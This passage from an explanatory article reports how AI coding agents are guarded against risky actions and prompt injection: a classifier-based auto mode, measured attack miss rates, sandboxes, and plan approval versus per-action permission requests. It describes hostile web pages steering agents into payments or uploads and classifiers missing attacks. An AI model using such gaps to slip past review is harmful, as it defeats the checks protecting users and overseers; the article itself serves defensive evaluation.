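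Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a classifier to review each action and block risky ones. It stopped 89% of the same commands. In a separate test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, it missed 12% of simulated attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. In late October 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

Anthropic commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was 0.09% even without the extra safeguards, so the models' own resistance accounts for most of that result. For GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, automatic review reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

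A classifier avoids the fatigue that affects human reviewers, but it can still miss an attack. Anthropic's documentation says that a classifier is not an isolation boundary and recommends adding a sandbox for unattended work. One drawback of sandboxes, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is that someone has to configure each new capability. After Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission requests fell by 84%, because commands that stayed within the sandbox's limits no longer needed approval.

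Users seem to engage more with a decision about the whole task than with decisions about individual actions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though many of those plans may have been poor. Approving the plan can't replace every later check. The user approves it before any agent has read the hostile page, so if the system can depart from its plan, a payment or an upload still needs a separate request when the agent is about to make it.
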